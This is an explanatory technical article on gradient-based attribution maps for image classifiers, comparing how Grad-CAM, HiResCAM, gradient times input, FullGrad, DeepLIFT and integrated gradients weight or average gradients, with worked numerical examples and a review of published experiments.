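# Grad-CAM, Gradient Times Input and the Averaging of Gradients in Attribution Maps

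## What does a gradient-based attribution map show, and where are gradients averaged?

An attribution map is an array of numbers that rates each location in a neural network's input by how much it mattered to one of the network's outputs. In practice, it is shown as a heatmap over a picture. Gradient-based methods compute the ratings from derivatives, which measure how strongly the output would react to small changes in the picture or in the numbers inside the network. People use the maps mainly to check whether a network that gives the right answer does so for a sensible reason. Some networks do not. For example, Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, mention networks that recognised horses by a copyright watermark and pneumonia by a metal token.

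The best-known method is Grad-CAM (2016), which generalised class activation mapping (CAM). Many related methods have followed. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, collect 57 papers on such methods and find that most differ in how they weight the network's internal features, which layer they take the features from, and how they evaluate the map. The averaging of gradients is part of the weighting.

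### One image classifier

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, explains these maps using a small convolutional neural network (CNN) that sorts photographs into cats and automobiles. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The layer slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the same weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, and the grid of sums is the filter's feature map. Each such feature detector is called a channel, and each position in its feature map is a cell, which corresponds to a patch of the photograph. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so an activation of zero means roughly that the detector found nothing at that cell.

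The second layer's filters take the first layer's feature maps as input, and pooling steps between layers shrink the grid, for instance by keeping only the largest of every four neighbouring numbers. Early layers respond to edges and blobs of colour, while later layers respond to things more like object parts. A cell's receptive field, the set of pixels that can influence it, is larger in later layers.

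The classifier head is the part of the network that comes after the layer being explained. If that layer is the last convolutional one, the head of Birchfield's network reduces each of 16 feature maps to a single number and combines the 16 numbers linearly. The result is the class score, or logit, which softmax (or sigmoid, if there are only two classes) would convert into a probability.

Now some notation. For one photograph, let A_kij be the activation of channel k at row i and column j, let y be the score of the class in question, and let Z be the number of cells in a feature map, so that Z = 196 for a grid of 14 by 14. The gradient is

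G_kij = ∂y / ∂A_kij

G_kij is the rate at which the score would change if that activation alone were changed slightly and the head recomputed everything after it. If G_kij = 3, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, works backwards from the score and computes all these derivatives together. A gradient-based method therefore usually needs only one forward and one backward pass, as Eshghi and colleagues note.

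The definition does not require a deep layer. A can be the image itself, with red, green and blue as its three channels, and then G holds a derivative for every pixel. Similarly, y can be any differentiable output, not just a class score. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) also explained the words of an image caption and the answers to questions about a picture.

### Sensitivity and contribution

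Suppose the score depends on two features, y = 3a + b, and for a given picture a = 0 and b = 2. The whole score of 2 then comes from b. The gradient is 3 for a and 1 for b, so by the gradient alone, a would seem three times as important. Multiplying each gradient by the value of its feature gives 0 for a and 2 for b, which correctly shows where the score came from.

The gradient alone measures sensitivity, meaning how the score would respond to a small change in a feature. Gradient times value is a first-order estimate of the feature's contribution, meaning how much the score would drop if the feature fell to zero and the score changed linearly along the way. The estimate is exact for a linear function such as y = 3a + b, but it can be poor for a deep network, whose score is nonlinear.

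Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same distinction with two investments that grow into a capital of C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂ after ten years. The gradient shows that the next dollar would add almost ten times as much in the second investment as in the first. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000.

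Papers use "local" and "global" in opposite ways. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a "local" attribution, because it describes an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the input, and gradient times value a "global" one. Draelos and Carin call the coefficients of a linear model the global explanation, because they hold for every input, and the products of coefficient and value the local explanation of one case. Both usages are reasonable, so it is safer to call the gradient or coefficient a "sensitivity" and the product a "contribution".

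With images, the confusion can produce odd heatmaps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a photograph that a network correctly classifies as a rooster, although yellow flowers hide part of the bird. A sensitivity map marks the flowers because changing those pixels in the right way would reveal more of the rooster and raise the score, but the flowers are not evidence of a rooster. Samek, Binder and colleagues make the general point in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) that partial derivatives do not, strictly speaking, explain a decision. The reason is easy to see in a linear classifier, where the sensitivity at a pixel is the size of that pixel's weight (or its square, in some versions), as *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) points out, and does not depend on the pixel's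 actual value.

Sensitivity is still useful. Someone who wants to fool a network with the smallest possible change to a picture needs to know it, but most people look at a heatmap to learn something else.

### The common template

Eshghi and colleagues write the usual form of a CAM-style map as a weighted sum of feature maps, with one weight per channel. Some methods keep a separate weight for every cell, so a slightly more general version is handier:

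L_ij = h( Σ_k W_kij · A_kij )

Here L_ij is the map's value at cell (i, j), W_kij is a weight the method derives from the gradients, and h is either the identity or a ReLU.

To compute a map, one picks a class and a layer, runs the image forward to record the activations A, and runs the class score backward to get the gradients G. Grad-CAM replaces all the gradients of a channel by their mean over the Z cells, so the channel has the same weight everywhere. HiResCAM, proposed by Draelos and Carin, skips the averaging and uses W_kij = G_kij. Both methods then multiply the weights by the activations, add up the channels at each cell, optionally clip negative values, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image. The version without averaging is gradient times input when the image itself takes the place of A. The older saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues (2014) don't fit the template, because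 they plot the size of the pixel gradients without multiplying them by anything.

Selvaraju and colleagues use a ReLU to set negative values to zero because they want only the features that support the class. They report that without it, their maps sometimes highlighted other objects and located the right one less accurately. The ReLU also removes evidence against the class from the map. Enlarging the 14 by 14 map by interpolation makes it look smoother but adds no information to its 196 values.

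### Four places where averaging enters

"Averaging the gradients" can mean several quite separate operations.

- Over locations, a method can give all the cells of a channel their mean gradient, and what is at stake is whether the map can still register that a feature counts for the class in one part of the picture and against it in another.
- Over channels, the template adds up the products at each cell, so that +5 from one channel and −5 from another come out as zero and a cell with strong conflicting evidence looks like an empty one.
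- Over modified copies of the input, SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy versions of the picture and integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a blank picture to the real one, and the issue is whether the gradient at a single point is typical of its surroundings.
- Over layers, a method can merge maps from shallow and deep layers, which buys finer detail at the risk of more noise and a weaker link to the class.

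These choices are independent, so one could average over fifty noisy copies and still keep a separate gradient for every cell. Only averaging over locations discards the gradients' positions. For this reason, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a position paper, warns against treating Grad-CAM as interchangeable with LayerCAM, a related method that keeps a separate gradient for each cell.

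The choice between the mean and the sum over locations matters much less. The two differ only by the factor Z, which is the same for every channel and cancels when the software rescales the finished map to run from 0 to 1.

### What one can ask of a map

Selvaraju and colleagues want a visual explanation to be class-discriminative, meaning that the map changes appropriately when one asks about a different class. In their photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. Guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method that discards negative gradients at every ReLU, produces nearly the same picture for both classes.

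They also demand high resolution. The resolution of a map is the smallest region of the input to which it can assign a separate value. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), for example, each cell of a 14 by 14 grid stands for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so the map can pick out the important part of a hand but not the boundary between two fingers. Even this overstates the map's precision. *FAME* (2026) reports that receptive fields in deeper networks are much larger than CAM-based methods assume, so a bright cell's value may come from pixels well outside its patch.

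An attribution map is complete if its attributions sum to the class score, or to the difference between that score and the score of a baseline such as an all-black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan adopt completeness as an axiom in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and show that integrated gradients satisfies it. Gradient times value is complete in the toy example above, since 0 + 2 = 2. Completeness is appealing because each attribution can then be read as a portion of the change in the score, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains. But it is a weak guarantee, because a map that credited the whole score to the top-left pixel would also be complete.

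Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the network computed. Selvaraju and colleagues define it as the ability to accurately explain the function the network has learned, and they concede that a perfectly faithful explanation would describe the entire model, which no one could read. Draelos and Carin set a narrower and stricter standard, that the map should mark the locations the network used for the prediction being explained. In their view, only a mathematical proof can establish that it does. Most other researchers rely on experiments, such as deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how far the score falls.

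A map can look right and fail this test, because a viewer compares it with the object in the picture and can't see the computation. If a network identifies trains by the tracks, a faithful map highlights the tracks, but an unfaithful map that highlights the train will look better. Ancona and colleagues expect people to prefer explanations that match their own expectations, and Draelos and Carin have some evidence that the map that looks better can be the less faithful one. They showed crowd workers 250 pairs of HiResCAM and Grad-CAM maps from a network whose structure guarantees that HiResCAM reproduces the terms of the class score exactly, while Grad-CAM does not. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be the one focused on the object, by 80% to 13% for sofas.

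Attribution maps can also look convincing because they reproduce the edges in the input image. When Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained parameters with random ones, guided backpropagation still produced convincing pictures, and so did gradient times input at the pixel level. A method can therefore copy the outline of a cat from the photograph even if the network hasn't found the cat.

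Birchfield's book gives an example of the opposite case, a map that looks broken but is correct. He trained a second cat-and-automobile network after adding a white 5-by-5-pixel square to the top-left corner of every automobile picture. The network scored 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on clean ones, so it had clearly learned to rely on the square. The brightest point of the map fell inside the square on 100% of marked images for Grad-CAM and 96% for the saliency map. According to its preface, the book is largely AI-written, and the experiment is a classroom demonstration, but the set-up is sound because the experimenter knows what the network relies on.

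On clean images, which contain no square, the Grad-CAM peak still landed in that corner 92% of the time and the saliency peak 56%. Birchfield counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, since it exposes the shortcut even when the trigger is missing. It may equally be a fault, because an absent square cannot have contributed to the score. A map that highlights the square's usual place may show what the network has learned in general while misrepresenting how it made that particular prediction.

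## Why does Grad-CAM average each channel's gradient over the image?

Grad-CAM's averaging step is easiest to understand as inherited from class activation mapping (CAM), the older method that it generalises. CAM works only on networks that average each feature map before classifying the image. In such a network, all cells of a channel have the same gradient, so averaging them changes nothing. Grad-CAM also averages gradients in networks where they differ from cell to cell, and the step needs another justification there.

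### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, started from the observation that a network trained only to name objects also learns a good deal about where they are. The convolutional layers hold this information, but it gets lost in the fully connected layers at the end, where every output has a separate weight for every input. CAM therefore requires a simpler classifier head. It reduces each feature map of the last convolutional layer to its mean, a step known as global average pooling, and the class score is a weighted sum of the means:

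y = Σ_k w_k · ( (1/Z) Σ_ij A_kij )

Here w_k is the learned weight that connects channel k to the class. A linear layer normally also adds a constant, the bias, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had little or no effect on classification.

One can add up the same terms in a different order, taking the cells one by one:

y = Σ_ij ( (1/Z) Σ_k w_k · A_kij )

The part in brackets now contains only activations from cell (i, j). It is that cell's contribution to the score, and the contributions of all cells add up to the score exactly. CAM's map shows these contributions, apart from the constant 1/Z, so it is complete. Its faithfulness at the level of cells is hard to dispute, because its values are the terms that the network adds up.

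For example, a two-by-two grid might have one channel that responds to fur and another that responds to wheels. For the class "cat", the fur channel might have a weight of 3 and the wheel channel a weight of −2.

| Cell | Fur activation | Wheel activation | Contribution to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | (3·4 − 2·0)/4 = 3 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | (3·2 − 2·0)/4 = 1.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | (3·0 − 2·4)/4 = −2 |
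| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | (3·2 − 2·0)/4 = 1.5 |

The mean activations are 2 for fur and 1 for wheels, so the network computes a score of 3·2 − 2·1 = 4. The four contributions also add up to 4.

CAM requires a head that averages each channel and then applies one linear layer, which most networks of the time didn't have. To use CAM on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, Zhou and colleagues replaced everything after the last convolutional layer with a new convolutional layer of 1,024 channels and the averaging head, then trained the result further on 1.3 million images. The share of images for which the network's top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. Networks for other tasks, such as captioning a picture, may not be able to use such a head at all.

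Zhou and colleagues also tested whether averaging each feature map was better than taking its maximum. They expected it to be, because a low activation anywhere lowers the mean. A network that averages therefore does best if it finds every part of the object, while a network that takes the maximum needs to find only the most distinctive part. In their experiment with GoogLeNet, another standard classifier, the averaging version classified about as well as the maximum version (35.0% against 35.6% errors) and located objects slightly better (56.4% against 57.8% errors). This result doesn't support the averaging in Grad-CAM, because the experiment averaged activations during training, which affects what the network learns, whereas Grad-CAM averages gradients after training, when the network no longer changes.

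### Why averaging loses nothing in a CAM network

Suppose one activation in channel k rises by a small amount δ. The channel's mean rises by δ/Z, and the score by w_k·δ/Z. The gradient is therefore

G_kij = w_k / Z

The right-hand side does not depend on i or j, so the gradient is the same at every cell. In the example, it is 3/4 = 0.75 at all four cells of the fur channel and −2/4 = −0.5 at all four cells of the wheel channel. Averaging over the four cells therefore leaves each channel's value unchanged.

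Selvaraju and colleagues use this fact to prove that Grad-CAM generalises CAM. On a CAM network, the mean gradient of a channel equals CAM's weight w_k apart from a factor of 1/Z, which cancels when the map is rescaled. Backpropagation therefore recovers CAM's weights without reading them from the last layer, which suggests using it in networks that have no such weights.

The proof doesn't show that averaging is better than other ways of pooling the gradients. If all the gradients of a channel are equal, their average is the same as their maximum or the gradient at any one cell. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM, which skips the averaging, also reduces to CAM on these networks. It is still reasonable to require a method to agree with CAM on them.

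Averaging therefore makes no difference at the last convolutional layer of many popular networks. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as having a CAM-type head. As expected, a later version of the paper by Selvaraju and colleagues reports identical localization errors for Grad-CAM and CAM on GoogLeNet, 60.09% for the first guess and 49.34% for the best of five. Zhou and colleagues had already published the same two numbers for the unmodified GoogLeNet, so they may have been carried over rather than measured again.

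A recent network takes the idea further. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, reserve a fixed group of R feature maps for each class and define the class score as the mean over all cells of all R maps. The gradient is then a positive constant for the maps of that class and zero for all others. The Grad-CAM map is simply the average of the class's own feature maps, and a single forward pass yields the maps for all classes at once. (Farvardin and Chapman give the constant as 1/R. It should be 1/(R·Z), but the missing factor has no effect on the rescaled map.)

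### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM applies the same recipe to any head through which one can backpropagate:

1. Run the image through the network and record the activations A_kij of a convolutional layer, after its ReLU.
2. Set the gradient to 1 at the score of the class in question and to 0 at all other classes, and backpropagate to the recorded layer to get G_kij.
3. Average the gradients of each channel over all cells: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij G_kij
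4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative values to zero: L_ij = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_kij )

In the example, α is 0.75 for fur and −0.5 for wheels. The weighted sums are 3, 1.5, −2 and 1.5, just as in CAM, and after the ReLU they are 3, 1.5, 0 and 1.5. These add up to 6, but the score is 4, so the final ReLU breaks completeness even on a network where the averaging is harmless.

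Selvaraju and colleagues show what the ReLU removes by flipping the sign of the gradients before averaging, which gives a map of 0, 0, 2 and 0 in the example. They call this a counterfactual explanation, because removing what the map highlights, here the wheel, should raise the network's score for the class.

With another head, the gradient need not be the same at every cell. The simplest case is a single fully connected layer, which multiplies every activation by a weight of its own:

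y = Σ_kij w_kij · A_kij + b

Now G_kij = w_kij, so the same feature can count strongly for the class in one cell, weakly in another and against it in a third. Step 3 replaces these weights with their mean.

VGG-16, the main network in the original Grad-CAM experiments, differs even more from the CAM case. After its last convolutional layer, a pooling step keeps only the largest of every four neighbouring activations. A small change in any of the other three has no effect on the score, so their gradients are zero. This makes at least three-quarters of the 196 gradients in each channel zero, and which ones are zero depends on the image. The pooled activations then pass through three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so the score is no longer a linear function of the activations. CAM also relied on that linearity. Without it, an activation times its gradient is only an estimate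 of the activation's contribution, whether or not one averages the gradients first.

### The reasons for a single weight

Selvaraju and colleagues describe α_k as capturing the "importance" of feature map k for the class. More precisely, if every activation in channel k rose by the same small amount δ, the score would rise by δ times the sum of the channel's gradients, which is δ·Z·α_k. So α_k measures how sensitive the score is to a uniform change across the whole channel, rather than to a change in a single activation.

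Having one number per channel can help explain a classification in words. In the later version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues combine α_k with a method by Bau and colleagues that names channels after the visual concepts they detect. As the explanation, they give the names of the five channels with the highest α_k and the five with the lowest. For a picture that a network classified as a bookstore, the names at the top included "book" and "shelf", and those at the bottom included "sky", "road", "water" and "car". Ranking the channels requires reducing each one to a single number, and the mean gradient is an obvious candidate.

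Weighting each channel's map by a single number assumes that a feature means the same thing wherever it occurs. This is plausible for everyday objects, since a whisker is evidence of a cat anywhere in a photograph. It also fits with convolution, which applies the same filter at every position. But a fully connected head can weight the same feature differently at different positions.

The Grad-CAM paper also describes α_k as a "partial linearization" of the part of the network after the chosen layer (the head). A head made of linear layers and ReLUs behaves like a linear function as long as changes to its input are too small to switch any ReLU on or off. Backpropagation finds the coefficients of this function by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers together, with the derivatives of the ReLUs (0 or 1) in between. This is a good reason to use gradients as weights but not to average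 them, because the linearized head has a separate coefficient for every activation. In VGG-16, with 512 channels of 196 cells, there are 100,352 coefficients, which Grad-CAM reduces to 512.

The only argument directly about the average concerns noise. Selvaraju and colleagues tried using each channel's maximum gradient instead, got slightly worse results, and suggested that the maximum may be less robust to noise. If a channel had one true weight, and the gradient at each cell were that weight plus independent noise, averaging over 196 cells would make the noise 14 times smaller, while the maximum would come from the cell with the largest upward error.

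Whether the argument works depends on why the gradients differ. Some of the variation is probably worth smoothing away. In VGG-16, a tiny difference between two neighbouring activations can determine which one has a gradient at all, and a map that credited only that one would be rather arbitrary. However, averaging also smooths away variation from the fully connected layers, which have separate weights for separate positions that the network learned because they helped it to classify.

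Draelos and Carin suspect that the averaging came from CAM's pooling layer. That seems likely, because Selvaraju and colleagues present Grad-CAM as a generalisation of CAM and mention noise only in an appendix.

### The original evidence

The main experiment used the ImageNet localization challenge, in which a system names the object in a photograph and draws a box around it. An answer counts as an error if the name is wrong or the box is too far off. Selvaraju and colleagues took an off-the-shelf VGG-16, trained without any boxes, and computed a Grad-CAM map for each class it predicted. They kept the cells above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. "Top-1" below refers to the network's first prediction, and "top-5" to the best of its first five.

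| Method | Top-1 localization error | Top-5 localization error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Plain pixel gradients | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM clearly beat plain gradients and, without any retraining, did about as well as CAM. This was the important result for practitioners, because they could get a usable map from an existing network.

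The comparison does not show that Grad-CAM's maps are better than CAM's. CAM had the lower top-5 error, and its top-1 error includes all the pictures that its modified network misclassified. By these figures, among pictures with a correct first guess, Grad-CAM drew an acceptable box for about 62% (43.49 out of 69.62) and CAM for about 64% (42.80 out of 66.60). The conditions also differed slightly. The localization errors for CAM and plain gradients were those published by Zhou and colleagues, who cut off their CAM maps at 20% of the maximum rather than the 15% used for Grad-CAM.

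More fundamentally, Draelos and Carin argue that localization is the wrong measure for an explanation. It measures how well a map agrees with the object's position, so a faithful map loses points whenever the network relies on something else. Localization is the right measure for finding objects without paying people to draw boxes.

Selvaraju and colleagues separately tested faithfulness, which does not depend on where the object is. They covered one patch of an image, recorded how much the class score changed, and repeated this across the whole image to obtain an occlusion map. They compared this map with each method's map by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank all locations in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The average correlation across 2,510 images from the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

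They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. The order of the scores supports this, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, so the Grad-CAM and occlusion maps often differ in which places they mark as important. It is also puzzling that CAM scored lower than Grad-CAM, because CAM's map consists of the exact terms of its network's class score, while Grad-CAM's map has no such guarantee on VGG-16. One reason may be that CAM needs a modified network, so the comparison was between networks as well as methods. Another may be that occlusion changes pixels, and each pixel affects many cells, so even a perfect list of cell contributions need not match an occlusion map.

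In the appendix, Selvaraju and colleagues report ablations that vary the averaging itself, which neither experiment did. They changed one step of Grad-CAM at a time and measured top-1 localization error again. Standard Grad-CAM has a higher error here than in the main experiment because they used one crop of each picture instead of ten.

| Variant of Grad-CAM | Top-1 localization error |
|---|---|
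| Standard (mean gradient) | 59.65% |
| Maximum gradient instead of the mean | 59.96% |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19% |
| Guided backpropagation's rule at each ReLU | 59.14% |
| No final ReLU | 74.98% |
| Deconvolution's rule at each ReLU | 83.95% |

Removing the final ReLU raised the error by 15 points. The only change that raised it more, by 24 points, was using the rule from deconvolution, an older pixel-level method that passes back positive gradients even where the activation is zero. Taking the mean gave an error 0.31 points lower than taking the maximum, a difference of about 155 pictures in a validation set of 50,000. This small difference is the only experimental support for the noise argument.

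Two variants had a lower error than standard Grad-CAM. One takes absolute values, which lowered the error by 1.5 points. But it counts evidence against a class as evidence for it, which is hard to defend in an explanation. Selvaraju and colleagues did not adopt it. They found that the maps looked a bit worse, and they point out that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the test hardly penalises a map that doesn't distinguish between classes. The other variant, the guided rule, also lowered the error but made the maps less class-discriminative. If a method can improve its score on this test by ignoring whether evidence is for or against a class, a gap of 0.31 points is a poor basis for choosing how to pool gradients.

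The ablations compared taking the mean of each channel's gradients with taking their maximum. Both methods give a channel one weight for the whole image, which discards the gradients' positions. No ablation left the gradients unpooled, so the results don't show whether discarding the positions is better than keeping them.

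## What does gradient times input measure, and when does it mislead?

Gradient times input doesn't pool gradients over locations at all. Feature i of an input x receives the attribution

R_i = x_i · ∂y/∂x_i

For a colour photograph, Ancona and colleagues add the products for each pixel's three colour values to get a single number. Gradient times input began as a way to sharpen gradient maps, but a better justification is that the products estimate contributions rather than sensitivities. The mathematics below also applies to HiResCAM, with a hidden layer's activations in place of x.

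### Estimating the effect of removing a feature

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a linear function with the same value and slopes. For the class score, it predicts the score of another input x′ from the gradients at x:

y(x′) ≈ y(x) + Σ_i (x′_i − x_i) · ∂y/∂x_i

Setting x′ to zero everywhere and rearranging gives

y(x) − y(0) ≈ Σ_i x_i · ∂y/∂x_i

The right-hand side is the sum of the gradient-times-input attributions. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that the method therefore has an implicit baseline of zero.

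The approximation ignores curvature and interactions between features. For example, if y = x₁² + x₁·x₂ and both features equal 1, the score is 2 and the gradients are 2x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₁ = 1. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) compares attribution methods by how they treat the terms this approximation omits.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
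|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Setting one feature at a time to zero | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Gradient times input overstates the squared term, because the slope of x₁² at 1 is twice its average slope between 0 and 1. It also counts the interaction x₁·x₂ in full for both features. Setting one feature at a time to zero gets the squared term right but still counts the interaction twice, since removing either factor removes the whole product. Integrated gradients, explained below, splits the interaction equally between the two features, and it is the only one of the three methods whose attributions add up to the score.

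### When the products add up to the score

In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input is complete. Doubling every input to such a network doubles the score, because ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z) for any positive k, and the linear layers scale in the same way. Hence

y(kx) = k·y(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives Σ_i x_i · ∂y/∂x_i = y(x). *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves this and extends it to networks with biases.

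An individual product can still differ from the drop in the score when its input is set to zero. For y = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the score is 5 and the products are 6 and −1. But setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 5, not 6, because the ReLU keeps the score from going below zero.

Now add a bias of −1, so that y = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1). The score drops to 4, while the products are still 6 and −1. The missing −1 is the bias times its own gradient. In general, for a ReLU network with biases b_m,

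y(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂y/∂x_i + Σ_m b_m · ∂y/∂b_m

The proof treats each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, which turns the network into one without biases. The remainder can be large. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift activations by averages stored during training. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these constant shifts are often much larger than the ordinary biases.

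Biases can also make the attributions jump when the input and output barely change. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit, ReLU(x − 10). Just below x = 10, the output and the attribution of x are both zero. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the gradient is 1, so x gets an attribution of 10.01 and the bias gets −10.

### FullGrad

Srinivas and Fleuret propose reporting the bias terms as well. A convolutional layer adds a channel's bias at every cell, so the bias contributes separately at each cell, and these contributions form a map. Their FullGrad method takes the gradient-times-input map and one bias map for every channel of every convolutional layer. It removes the signs, rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the image and adds the maps together.

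*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes FullGrad as exactly complete. That holds only for the signed terms in the equation above, which add up to y(x) itself rather than to y(x) − y(0). The finished heatmap omits the biases of fully connected layers, and its values are made absolute and rescaled, so they no longer add up to y(x). Srinivas and Fleuret themselves call the heatmap approximate.

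They also prove that no map can, in general, have both of two properties one might want. The first is that, as long as the network behaves like one particular linear function, the map depends only on that function's weights and bias. The second is that the score can be recovered from the map and the input. A linear function of D inputs has D weights and a bias, which makes D + 1 numbers, but a map has only D.

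In their experiments, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad rated least important changed a VGG-16's output less than blacking out those rated least important by Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or plain gradients. But a version that kept the signs was better at turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels. In *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used the maps to outline objects. FullGrad overlapped better with the true outlines than Grad-CAM on everyday photographs (28.2% against 25.3%) but worse on pictures of industrial surface defects (22.1% against 25.7%). Like localization errors, these overlaps don't measure faithfulness.

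### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Two methods are closely related to gradient times input, although they look quite different from it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and distributes it backwards through the network. It splits each neuron's share of the score among that neuron's inputs, in proportion to each input's activation times its weight. The variant ε-LRP adds a small number ε to the denominator of these proportions to avoid dividing by zero.

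Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT distributes the difference between the score on the actual input and the score on a chosen reference input among the input features. It also runs the reference through the network to compare each neuron's activation with its activation on the reference.

Ancona and colleagues show that one can compute both methods by changing the factor that ordinary backpropagation applies at each nonlinearity. Here z is the value that enters the nonlinearity f, and bars mark values for the reference input. The DeepLIFT row is for its "Rescale" rule.

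| Method | Factor at each nonlinearity | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | x |
| ε-LRP | f(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | x − x̄ |

For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the derivative, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. So when ε is negligible, ε-LRP is the same as gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, even if the network has biases.

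DeepLIFT agrees with ε-LRP if the reference is zero, the network has no biases, and the nonlinearity f satisfies f(0) = 0. Every reference value inside the network is then also zero, so the two factors in the table are equal. In a ReLU network without biases, all three methods therefore give the same attributions. Tanh also satisfies f(0) = 0, so DeepLIFT and ε-LRP agree in a tanh network without biases. Gradient times input differs from them in that network because tanh(z)/z is not the derivative of tanh.

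The sigmoid function has a value of 0.5 at zero, so at z = 0.01 the LRP factor is about 50, although the true slope is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids.

In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) state that DeepLIFT is equivalent to gradient times input, but they don't mention that this holds only under certain conditions. Their example of saturation shows why those conditions matter.

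### Saturation

The example is the function

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

In this example, x is the only input, and the score equals x between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives 2·0 = 0, even though setting x to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0. The Taylor estimate fails because the function is flat at x = 2 but rises between 0 and 1.

DeepLIFT gets this case right. The ReLU's input is −1 at x = 2 and 1 at the zero reference, and its outputs are 0 and 1, so its average slope between the two points is 0.5. The two minus signs in the function cancel, so the attribution is 0.5·2 = 1.

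The full-gradient decomposition gives yet another answer, attributing the score of 1 to the first constant in the formula and nothing to x or to the constant inside the ReLU. At x = 0, it attributes 1 to the first constant and −1 to the constant inside the ReLU. The score therefore rises because a negative bias term disappears, which is accurate but doesn't help much in judging whether x mattered.

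Saturation also defeats the obvious alternative of removing features one at a time. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output stops rising once the sum of two inputs reaches 1:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

When both inputs are 1, either is enough to keep the score at 1. The gradients are zero, and so is the effect of removing either input alone. A face detector that needs only one visible eye would behave this way, and both methods would assign each eye zero importance.

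Softmax probabilities flatten out near 1, so their gradients are tiny for confident predictions. Explaining the class score instead avoids this common source of saturation, although the hidden layers can still saturate.

### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients addresses saturation by averaging the gradient over inputs between a baseline x̄ and the actual input:

R_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂x_i ( x̄ + α(x − x̄) ) dα

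The integral is the average gradient with respect to feature i along the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to x (α = 1). In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, so the attribution is 0.5·2 = 1, which equals the rise in the score.

Software approximates the average from a finite number of points. At 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, for instance, the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which again average 0.5. Each point requires its own forward and backward pass, so the method is slower than gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT is usually a good approximation and faster to compute, except in networks that multiply features together, where it can violate completeness.

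Averaging gradients over inputs along the path keeps a separate value for every feature, unlike Grad-CAM's averaging over locations. Suppose the top-left pixel has a gradient of 4 halfway along the path and 2 at the actual picture, while the top-right pixel has gradients of −2 and −4. Averaging over these two inputs gives 3 for the left pixel and −3 for the right one, whereas averaging over the two locations at the actual picture gives −1 for both.

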